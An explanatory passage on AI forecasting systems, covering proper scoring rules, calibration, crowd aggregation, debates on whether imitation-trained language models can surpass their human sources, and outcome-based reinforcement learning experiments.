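# Independent forecasting by AI systems and the division of analytic work between people and machines

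## Forecasting, imitation and how predictions are scored

Judgemental forecasting means weighing evidence to estimate the probability of an event when no single statistical model settles the answer. Analysts do it when they estimate how likely a ceasefire is to hold or a regulator is to approve a drug. In recent years researchers and companies have built forecasting systems for the same work. A forecasting system combines one or more language models with software that searches for news, prompts the models, and aggregates and corrects their forecasts. Although language models begin by learning to imitate what people write, the best systems now come close to the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant gap between a team of ten systems and a team of ten professional forecasters.

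### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). Training starts with text that people wrote, such as books, web pages and news. At each position, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. The program then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words.

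This procedure favors the model that best predicts what a person would write. When a sentence begins "The chance of a recession next year is about", the lowest penalty goes to a model whose probabilities match the figures that commentators put there. If commentators as a group overestimate the chance of a recession, a model that fits their text perfectly will too. Imitation training, in the broad sense, is any training that teaches a model to reproduce what people wrote or judged.

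Developers then add reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The training target depends on the scorer. It is still human judgement when people pick the better of two answers, but it is correctness when a program checks a sum or runs a piece of code. Forecasts can be scored against what happened, and training a model on those scores is called outcome training.

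It is fair to ask whether a language model can judge better than the people it learned from. One reason for doubt is that, in its training text, the model has little besides human judgement to learn judgement from. But the text also contains more facts than any one person has read, and reinforcement learning can reward correct answers that few people would have given. Some forecasters have changed their minds about this. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he had thought language models might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but he dropped that doubt once models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Forecasting is a useful way to test the question because events, rather than human graders, determine the correct answer.

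### A question and its resolution rule

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that puts questions about future events to language models and to people. One example in the paper comes from Metaculus, a website where members post probabilities and collect scores. The question resolves Yes if the Cavendish, the ordinary supermarket banana, makes up less than 50% of the world's banana exports in any year from 2018 to 2034, and No otherwise. Cavendish plants are clones of one another, and a fungus is spreading through the plantations, much as an earlier fungus ended the export trade in the variety that the Cavendish replaced. In July 2024, Metaculus members jointly put the chance at 48%.

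The resolution rule fixes a quantity, a threshold and a period, so that people who disagree about bananas now can agree later on who was right. Opinion polls differ because, as Metaculus points out, they often have no single right answer. Resolution rules rarely cover every case, though. This one leaves open whether a genetically modified Cavendish still counts as a Cavendish, which a careful forecaster would consider.

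A forecaster has to reach a figure like the 48% by weighing how fast the fungus travels, how long replanting takes, and whether shoppers would accept a modified fruit, because no formula produces it. Other questions in the same benchmark are more statistical. One is whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a given date than on the day the forecast is due, which a forecaster can answer mostly from temperature records.

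### The Brier score

The usual penalty for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

A forecast of 70% has a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Researchers average the scores over many questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question (the "fence-sitter" in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*) gets exactly 0.25.

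Honesty pays under this rule. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and compare what different statements cost on average.

| Stated probability | Cost if it happens | Cost if it does not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

A forecaster who correctly judges the chance to be 70%, and says so, receives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises the penalty to 0.25, which is no better than that of a forecaster who knows nothing and says 50%. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*.

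Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Many rules that seem natural lack it, such as one described in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* that awards points equal to the probability placed on what happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the truthful answer of 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while a false answer of 5% earns 0.80. Prizes can undermine even a proper rule, since a contest that pays only the winner encourages long shots. Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total score, and considers the result essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

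### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% about 20% of the time, and so on. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. If 30 of 100 questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who says 30% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster sorts the same questions into 50 unlikely ones, to which she gives 10% and of which 5 happen, and 50 open ones, to which she gives 50% and of which 25 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is better (lower), at 0.17, because she can tell likelier events from less likely ones, an ability called discrimination. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, while a calibration chart shows only calibration and so is weak evidence of skill on its own.

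### The log score and the head-to-head score

Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some sets are harder than others. Metaculus therefore compares forecasters on the same questions, using the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, the log score is proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty far more heavily. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. The same mistake adds only about 0.02 to a Brier score. One reckless forecast can therefore ruin a contestant's result under the log score but barely affect it under the Brier score.

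The head-to-head score compares two forecasters, A and B:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*p*A / *p*B)

Here *p*A and *p*B are the probabilities that A and B gave to what happened. A score of zero means that they did equally well, and a positive score means that A did better. If A says 80% and B says 70%, A gains 13 points if the event happens and loses 41 if it does not. If the true chance is 70%, A loses about 3 points per question on average. A score of −20 on a yes-or-no question could mean, for example, that A gave 57% to what happened and B gave 70%.

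A single question can change these averages a good deal. When Metaculus compared AI systems with professionals on 99 questions in spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval was 3.6 points either side of the average, so a difference of a point or two in a contest of that size means little. Metaculus also publishes a Peer score, the average of an entrant's head-to-head scores against everyone else on the question.

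### Crowds, superforecasters and Pro forecasters

A crowd forecast is the median, or some other aggregate, of many people's forecasts. It tends to be hard to beat because averaging reduces error when people disagree. Suppose one person forecasts 50% and another 90%, which average to 70%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.13, while the squared error of the 70% forecast is 0.09. If it does not happen, the mean is 0.53 and the 70% forecast's squared error is 0.49. The reduction is 0.04 either way. It grows with the square of the difference between the two forecasts, and is zero when they agree.

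Which forecasters to include in the crowd is less obvious. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis of past Metaculus forecasts, treats the choice as a trade-off between having better forecasters and having more of them. Karger and colleagues note that on Metaculus, the pool of all forecasters consistently beat pools of the best 5 to 30.

Individuals differ in skill, however, and the main evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began funding in 2011. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, scored their forecasts, and each year moved roughly the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. A company called Good Judgment continues the work.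 In a 2015 paper, summarised by the Hindustan Times, Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This result does not measure talent alone, because the superforecasters also worked in teams with one another.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports that a growing body of research indicates that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Luck alone would not produce this pattern. Among thousands of entrants, some will top the table by luck, but they would fall back to the average the next year. In the paper's own data, from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, intelligence measured beforehand consistently predicted accuracy.

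In 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 200 questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. The public's median forecast scored 0.121 and the superforecasters' scored 0.096. Some of this gap comes from effort and discussion, because the public had an hour for 20 questions, while the superforecasters had nine days and could read each other's reasoning for about half of that time. The superforecaster benchmark is also ageing, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) still uses those 2024 forecasts.

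Metaculus selects forecasters with strong records and pays them as Pro forecasters. In July 2026, it responded to a critic who had said the selection was based on recent performance. Metaculus said that every Pro had forecast at least 176 questions that had since resolved, that the median Pro had forecast over 900, and that the threshold for superforecasters was 100. It estimates that every Pro ranks in the top 0.1% of its members. Because Pros and superforecasters are selected differently, matching one group does not mean that a system matches the other.

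### Three senses of "independent"

People call an AI forecast independent when they mean quite different things.

One meaning of "independent" is that no person takes part. The system reads the question, searches, and submits a number that nobody edits. A system can be automated in this way and still copy its forecast, for example by looking up the market price and submitting it.

Strictly, an *independent forecast* is one made without seeing human forecasts or market prices for the same question. Karger and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with and without the crowd forecast in its prompt. On questions from markets and forecasting sites, including the crowd forecast improved its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.107. On questions from data series, where no crowd forecast exists, it scored 0.138 in both conditions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that a system that relies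 on market prices "will move when the market moves", even when the market is overreacting to the news.

Human forecasters face the same temptation. Philipp Schoenegger enters all his numbers on the first day of a tournament so that other people cannot sway him, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. Metaculus hides the crowd forecast on many tournament questions for an opening period, and in contests between AI systems and Pro forecasters, it hides the Pros' forecasts from the systems. Hiding forecasts has limits, because a system that reads the news also reads what pundits expect.

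The most demanding sense of independence is that the system's errors differ from those of people. A model that never sees a human forecast might still share human errors it absorbed from its training text. Conversely, a system might start from the crowd forecast and correct it where the crowd is usually wrong. How much a machine forecast can add to an existing human one depends on whether their errors differ, since averaging two identical forecasts changes nothing. An organiser can arrange automation and blinding in advance, but can tell whether errors differ only after many questions have resolved.

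### The steps of an analysis

Putting a probability on a question is one part of an analyst's job. A whole analysis runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a question whose answer would matter to somebody.
2. Define it, with a resolution rule.
3. Gather evidence.
4. Break the problem into parts and find a starting point, such as how often similar events have happened before.
5. Weigh the evidence and state a probability.
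6. Check the forecast against others, or combine it with them.
7. Explain the reasons.
8. Decide what to do.

Analysts move back and forth between these steps and repeat several of them when news arrives. Metaculus's prompt for its own test systems deals mainly with steps 4 and 5. A search service supplies the news, and the model then writes the time remaining, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario for No and one for Yes, and a probability. The system from the company Cassi, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, covers more of the steps. It generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, runs several models, and uses another model to turn their reasoning into one forecast.

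In a contest, the organisers do steps 1 and 2 for everyone, and accuracy scores do not measure step 8. Paying clients want more than accurate forecasts. Metaculus offers to help them split a broad uncertainty into questions, and its Pros give reasons for their numbers, as they did in monthly reports on respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The client still makes the decision. A fruit importer who accepts the 48% for the Cavendish, for example, has to work out what a collapse would cost, what a second variety would cost, and how much risk the firm can bear.

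## Theory on whether an imitator can exceed the people it learned from

Learning by imitation seems most limiting when a forecasting system weighs evidence. The system can search faster than any person, but if it learned to weigh what it finds from text that people wrote, it seems bound to repeat their judgements, including their mistakes. According to the ceiling argument, such a model can at best match its human sources. Replies to this argument don't all address the same ceiling, because a model can beat every individual it learned from without beating the average of their forecasts, which is usually more accurate.

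### The case for a ceiling

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) describe a language model as a translation machine, in the broad sense that it turns one way of saying something into another. In their account, its sentences can be new without adding knowledge, and it presents claims as true if they are common in its training text and as false if they are rare, whatever the facts.

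They illustrate this with an imaginary language model in 1633 that has learned from everything published up to then. It would call Galileo's view that the earth goes round the sun baseless, because the texts it learned from would be full of Aristotle, Ptolemy and their followers. It would also have no way to tell that Galileo's heresy was right and that the far more popular astrology of the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe was wrong.

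Felin and Holweg argue that people can hold a belief that the evidence does not yet support and then produce the evidence. They call this mismatch a data-belief asymmetry, and their main example is powered flight. Around 1900 the data looked unfavorable. Joseph LeConte, a prominent American scientist, observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and concluded that people never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin agreed. The Wright brothers studied how birds bank and turn rather than how much they weigh. They split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they built. They used their causal theory to decide which data to collect. On this view, a model that only extends past patterns would have predicted, as LeConte did, that people would never fly.

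The flight example is weaker evidence than it seems. Felin and Holweg concede that they chose it with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or merely early. A forecaster has to assign probabilities to such beliefs before anyone knows the outcome. Someone who gave every inventor of a flying machine a 90% chance of success would have had a terrible Brier score over the nineteenth century. LeConte and Kelvin were people too, so the example distinguishes the Wrights from nearly everyone else as much as it distinguishes people from machines. The Wrights also made their belief come true by acting on it, which a contestant in a forecasting tournament can rarely do.

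Some of the evidence is also dated. Felin and Holweg cite findings that language models had trouble when researchers reworded familiar logic puzzles. They also point to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles meant to be unsolvable by memorization, as a test of what the models lacked. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has since verified that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, scored 97.5% on the first version. That score is evidence against a ceiling on what language models can do. But developers train such models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so it doesn't show whether imitation alone has a ceiling. In a footnote, Felin and Holweg allow that future systems might replicate the kind of reasoning they describe.

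### A forecaster's change of mind

The forecaster Robert de Neufville once held a practical version of the ceiling view. In July 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *Telling the Future*, that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. The post was titled "Language Models Still Can't Forecast". By August 2026 he had withdrawn the claim, partly because of models' progress in mathematics and partly because of their results in recent tournaments, which he likens to exhibition matches.

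His other reason is that he now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting. De Neufville still thinks that models have worse judgement than people, because they lack the tacit sense of how things tend to go that comes from living. But human forecasters often use judgement in place of an analysis that would take too long, and a machine can simply do the analysis. He estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and can look up how often similar things have happened for almost every part of a question. For one tournament question, a system from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he also says that the systems sometimes misapply probability, show too much confidence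 or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

If he is right, a system could exceed the people it learned from just by applying ordinary competence to far more material than a person has time to read. It would not need better judgement than theirs at any single step. This would not help on questions where there is little to read.

### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, questions whether "imitation" is the right word for what training rewards. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, as in "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict the 89 that comes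 next. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, the writer could still multiply them easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product.

Ordinary training text teaches a language model what people think, but the news reports in it also teach some forecasting. A journalist who writes "On Tuesday the central bank raised interest rates" only needs to know what happened. A model that has read only as far as "On Tuesday the central bank" has to predict the next word, and it gets a lower penalty if it gave a high probability to "raised". The correct word depends on what the bank did, not on anyone's opinion.

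Yudkowsky extends the point to mistakes. A model can better predict that a columnist will exaggerate the risk of a recession if it has good estimates of both the risk and the columnist's habits. He compares the model to an actress, who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

This weakens the thought experiment about 1633. A model that only counted mentions would favor Ptolemy's theory, but training would also penalize the model for every number it got wrong when predicting an astronomer's log. By then Johannes Kepler had published planetary tables, based on a sun-centered theory, that were more accurate than the old ones. In 1631 the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the sun, as Kepler had predicted. Training would have rewarded a model for using Kepler's theory to predict the log and Ptolemy's to predict the textbook. But the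 model might still have repeated the textbook's opinion if asked about Galileo.

Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". They replied that although no person could predict text almost perfectly, predicting it well enough to function like a typical person is within human ability, and that we can infer little about a real system's score from the difficulty of a perfect one. Yudkowsky then confirmed a narrower reading of his claim, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. This answers the view that human text cannot teach more than human ability, but it does not establish that any model makes the improvement.

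The incentive to learn to forecast may also be weak. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so a model may be trained on a later article about the rate rise before it sees the earlier one, and then predict "raised" from memory. And a model that has separate estimates of the true risk and of the columnist's exaggeration will still produce the exaggeration when a prompt calls for a column. Developers need a further step, such as training on outcomes, to get the better estimate out.

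### Noise and bias

A simpler reply to the ceiling argument relies on averaging. Suppose a judge's stated probability differs from the true chance by a fixed amount, the bias, plus a random amount that varies from case to case, the noise. The judge's mean squared error is then

Mean squared error = bias² + (standard deviation of the noise)²

The part of the expected Brier score that depends on the forecaster is the squared bias plus the variance of the noise. For a judge with a bias of 0.05 and noise of standard deviation 0.15, this is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025. If 25 such judges make independent random errors, averaging their forecasts divides the variance by 25 and leaves the squared bias unchanged, so the total falls to 0.0025 + 0.0009 = 0.0034, about a seventh of what it was. A model that learned only from these judges, and learned to state the average of what they would say, would be far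 more accurate than any of them.

The gain depends on how much of the error is noise and on whether the noise is independent. When judges' errors are correlated, extra judges add little. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of language models in a mathematics contest, gives the effective number of votes as

Effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of votes and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 and 25 judges count as about 3. However many judges join, they never count as more than 3.3.

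| Judges | Error of one | Error of the average of 25 | Error of the average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias 0.05, independent noise 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.0034 | 0.0025 |
| Bias 0.05, noise 0.15 with correlation 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.0099 | 0.0093 |
| Bias 0.15, independent noise 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |

A single judge is equally inaccurate in every row. In the last row, where nearly all the error is bias, a crowd of any size, or a perfect imitator of that crowd, is hardly more accurate than one judge.

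### Models of a single judge

An imitator can also remove noise when it has only one teacher. Psychologists found this using a method called judgemental bootstrapping. Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the test scores, to reproduce that person's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' judgements correlated 0.28 with the true diagnoses, while the formulas' judgements correlated 0.31. Robyn Dawes (1971) modeled a graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon in the same way. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the students, while the formula's ratings correlated 0.25.

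The gains are small, but any gain is striking. The formula can beat the judge it imitates because it applies the judge's rule consistently, while people tire or let the last case affect the next one. Suppose a judge's ratings correlate 0.8 with the formula's, and the variation in the judge's ratings that the formula misses is pure noise. If the formula's ratings correlate 0.40 with the truth, the judge's will correlate 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The gap narrows or reverses if some of the judge's departures from the formula reflect real insight. The formula also copies every consistent mistake, so if a committee overrates applicants from famous colleges, the formula will too.

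Researchers recently did something similar with language models. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), they fine-tuned two small models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) and combined their answers. On 89 management research pitches, the combined answers were right 63% of the time, compared with 42% for a majority vote of 48 experts. The models had learned from traces left by institutions, not from these experts, so the result does not show that an imitator can exceed the people it learned from. It does show that imitating one human source can be more accurate than asking another.

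### The chess experiment

A language model learns how likely each continuation is, rather than automatically averaging the people it imitates. Whether it outperforms those people depends on how it chooses among the continuations. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked this out in theory and tested it on chess. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model does better than the best expert behind its training data.

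The first result is that a model can't outperform the best expert, on average, if every expert contributes equally to the data and the model picks each option exactly as often as the experts did. It will only match the average expert. To do better, the model has to favor the likelier options. A setting called temperature controls this by raising each option's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to one.

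If four players in ten find the right move in a position and the other six each make a different blunder, a model that imitates them plays the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near zero almost always. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, so it reduces scattered errors but makes a shared error more frequent. If the six players all make the same blunder, the share of right moves drops from 40% to 31% at a temperature of 0.5, and to almost nothing near zero.

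Zhang and colleagues trained small models on games from the website Lichess, limiting the data to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received only the moves and result of each game as text, without the board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A player with a 450-point lead can expect to take more than 90% of the points, so the model trained on players rated up to 1000 was much stronger than those players. Lowering that model's temperature raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%, with most of the benefit coming from a small number of positions.

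The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player of 1500, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found that moves in common positions varied less in the data sets with higher rating limits, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, weak players' mistakes tend to cancel out, while stronger players share gaps in their knowledge. Forecasting systems mostly compete with the best people, so the 1500 model may be the closer parallel. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

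### Later work on transcendence and weak teachers

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two further ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, generated text from simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained a small language model, GPT-2, on that text. In the first test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest in random ways. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because experts repeated the true answer more often than any particular false one.

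Real experts tend to share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tested what they call skill selection. Each expert knew only certain areas, and the researchers varied how closely the experts kept to those areas when writing. With enough experts writing mostly about what they knew, the model became accurate even though each expert knew only a small part of the whole. Selection can work even when the majority is wrong, as long as people who know a subject write more about it than others do. This may be true of crop diseases, but it is less clearly true of elections, which nearly everyone writes about.

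The remaining route is skill generalization, in which a model combines facts that no single expert knew all of. In the Cavendish banana question, for example, one author may have written about how fast the fungus spreads and another about how long replanting takes. A model that learned both could draw a conclusion that neither author reached. This route comes closest to answering Felin and Holweg, because the conclusion would be new. Somebody must still have written down the facts, though, and the model must have learned how to combine them.

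Researchers at OpenAI led by Collin Burns (2023) studied a related effect, weak-to-strong generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and the student outperformed its teacher. When they changed the training to let the student keep its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, though it remained below GPT-4 trained on correct answers. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students closed much less of the gap between their teachers and models trained on correct answers. Zhang and colleagues cite this work among the signs that models can improve on their teachers. But GPT-4 had already learned most of what it needed from human text, and the weak answers mainly showed it which task to do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that poor labels need not limit a capable model, but weak evidence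 on whether human text as a whole does.

### Shared errors and unfamiliar conditions

Averaging and majority votes both fail when models make the same errors, as language models often do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

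*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found a smaller overlap in errors among nine models on questions with known answers. Pairs with different pre-training (the initial training on text) agreed on their errors 44% of the time, about 12 points more than chance, compared with 42% for pairs with the same pre-training. Since sharing pre-training did not increase agreement, the overlap probably comes from something all the models share, such as similar human text or wrong answers that would tempt anybody.

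The ceiling argument depends on whether models make the same mistakes as people, and neither study compares the two. The figures from the study of research pitches allow a rough check. The models were wrong on 33 of the 89 pitches and the experts on 52, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 19. They were both wrong on 20. In that small sample, the models had not learned to make the experts' particular mistakes.

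Conditions absent from the training data are harder for every reply to address. Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that a model is used in situations like those in its training, and they say that extending the theory to reasoning would mean giving up this assumption. A linear formula modeled on an admissions committee has no weight for a qualification the committee never saw. Yudkowsky's argument concerns what training rewards, and training can only reward predictions about text that exists. A system with search can read this morning's news, but it still has to judge how much weight to give an unprecedented event. People face the same difficulty, so Felin and Holweg must also claim that causal theories let people handle it better, and their examples show that a few people sometimes have.

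### What each side predicts

If Felin and Holweg are right, systems should do worst, relative to people, on questions where the past is a poor guide, and this gap should persist as models improve. If the averaging argument is right, a system could beat any individual but not the crowd, so it would be consistent with a system passing most people and then leveling off at the accuracy of a good crowd. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to expect systems to stop improving at the level of either an individual or a crowd. De Neufville's later view implies that a system's advantage should be largest where there is most to read, and should shrink when the system and the people work from the same short briefing.

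| Evidence | If imitation sets a ceiling | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Independent forecasts compared with a strong crowd | Systems approach the crowd's accuracy and stop there | Systems go past it |
| Direction of errors | Systems err where people err | Many errors differ |
| Questions with no close precedent | People keep their lead as models improve | The lead shrinks, as it does on routine questions |
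| Training on outcomes | Helps on kinds of question that recur | Helps on new kinds as well |

Training on outcomes goes beyond imitation. If it makes a system more accurate than the crowd, pure imitation could still have a limit, but that limit would no longer apply to forecasting systems. Felin and Holweg's wider claim, that learning from past data of any kind is backward-looking, would then depend on questions without precedent, which are rare in forecasting contests and slow to resolve.

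## Experiments in training models on outcomes

Outcome training scores a model's forecasts against actual events, so the training target does not limit the model to human accuracy. Most of the experiments use questions that have already resolved and hide the results from the model, so that researchers do not have to wait for events.

### One training step

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a worked recipe for users of the company's model-training service. It includes a question about whether Real Madrid would beat Paris Saint-Germain in July 2025. The model receives the question, the resolution rule, the closing time and summaries of six articles available the day before the match, but not the market price.

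The model answers the same question 32 times. It picks its words partly at random, so its reasoning and probabilities vary. Suppose four of the answers gave Real Madrid the chances below. Real Madrid did not win, so the outcome is 0.

| Forecast | Squared error | Compared with the average error of 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | Better by 0.145 |
| 30% | 0.09 | Better by 0.065 |
| 40% | 0.16 | Worse by 0.005 |
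| 60% | 0.36 | Worse by 0.205 |

The program then adjusts the model so that the words of the first two answers become more likely and the words of the last two less likely, in proportion to the figures in the last column. The recipe applies this step to 16 questions at a time and repeats it 128 times. Most of the experiments below use some version of this method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

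Training adjusts the reasoning as well as the final number, although nobody grades the reasoning. If the 10% forecast rested on a false belief that Real Madrid's goalkeeper was injured, training would still make that reasoning more likely. A badly wrong forecast can also be rewarded by luck. If Real Madrid had won, the 60% forecast would have earned the largest reward, even if a well-informed forecaster would have said 30%.

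The method works only if the model's original training data does not reveal the results. Developers therefore try to use questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest text in that data.

### Why a noisy outcome still teaches the right probability

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and the model says 70% in one answer and 90% in another. If the event happens, the 90% forecast beats the average of the two errors by 0.04, so training favors it. If the event does not happen, the 70% forecast beats the average by 0.16. Over many such questions, the average advantage of the 70% forecast is

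0.3 × 0.16 − 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.02

Suppose a model trained with a proper scoring rule forecasts 80% for events that happen 70% of the time. On average, seven outcomes in ten push the forecast up and three push it down, but each downward correction is four times as large, so the forecast moves toward 70%.

Experimenters need thousands of different questions because individual outcomes are noisy. In this example, it takes about 84 questions for the average advantage of the 70% forecast to reach twice its standard error. Showing with the same confidence that 70% is better than 75% takes more than 1,300. Sampling more answers to one question doesn't reduce this noise, because 32 forecasts about Real Madrid are all scored against the result of a single match.

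### Filtering and ranking the model's own reasoning

In an early experiment in 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues had a model write several chains of reasoning for each question, then fine-tuned a model on the chains whose forecasts had scored better than the human crowd's. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. The model still learned by imitation, but outcomes helped determine which machine-written reasoning it imitated.

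Training a model on forecasts selected for beating the crowd's can teach it to exaggerate. If the crowd correctly forecasts 70%, a forecast of 90% is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten, while a forecast of 50% is closer only when the event doesn't happen, which is three times in ten. The selected examples will lean toward extreme forecasts unless the experimenters limit how far a forecast may depart from the crowd's.

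Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained models without using any crowd forecasts. Turtel and Franklin work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that has its own system for generating training questions. The researchers took 12,100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and used two small models, each with 14 billion parameters. Each model used news summaries to write two different forecasts per question, and the researchers trained it to prefer the one closer to the outcome. They tested the trained models on 2,300 questions that resolved after all the training questions.

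The experiment also included a control version of each model, trained on pairs in random order. The control received the same news and reasoning, so any advantage over it must come from the outcomes.

| Model | Brier score before training | After training on random order | After training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

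Both trained models were significantly more accurate than their controls and about as accurate as GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, which scored 0.196. Phi-4's control achieved a third of the total improvement. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 had more to learn from the news because its knowledge cutoff was earlier.

Ranking has the same weakness as selection, since it records which forecast was closer but not by how much. In the 70% example, the 90% forecast would win seven comparisons out of ten. The results fit this account. After training, the share of DeepSeek's forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 23% to 33%, but the share that missed by more than about 71 points also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5%. The model's forecasts became bolder, which helped overall on these questions.

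### Reinforcement learning on market questions

A second study from the same company, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), based the reward on the size of each error, using the negative of the Brier score. The researchers again started from DeepSeek-R1 14B. They trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions with news headlines, and in a larger run added 100,000 software-generated questions.

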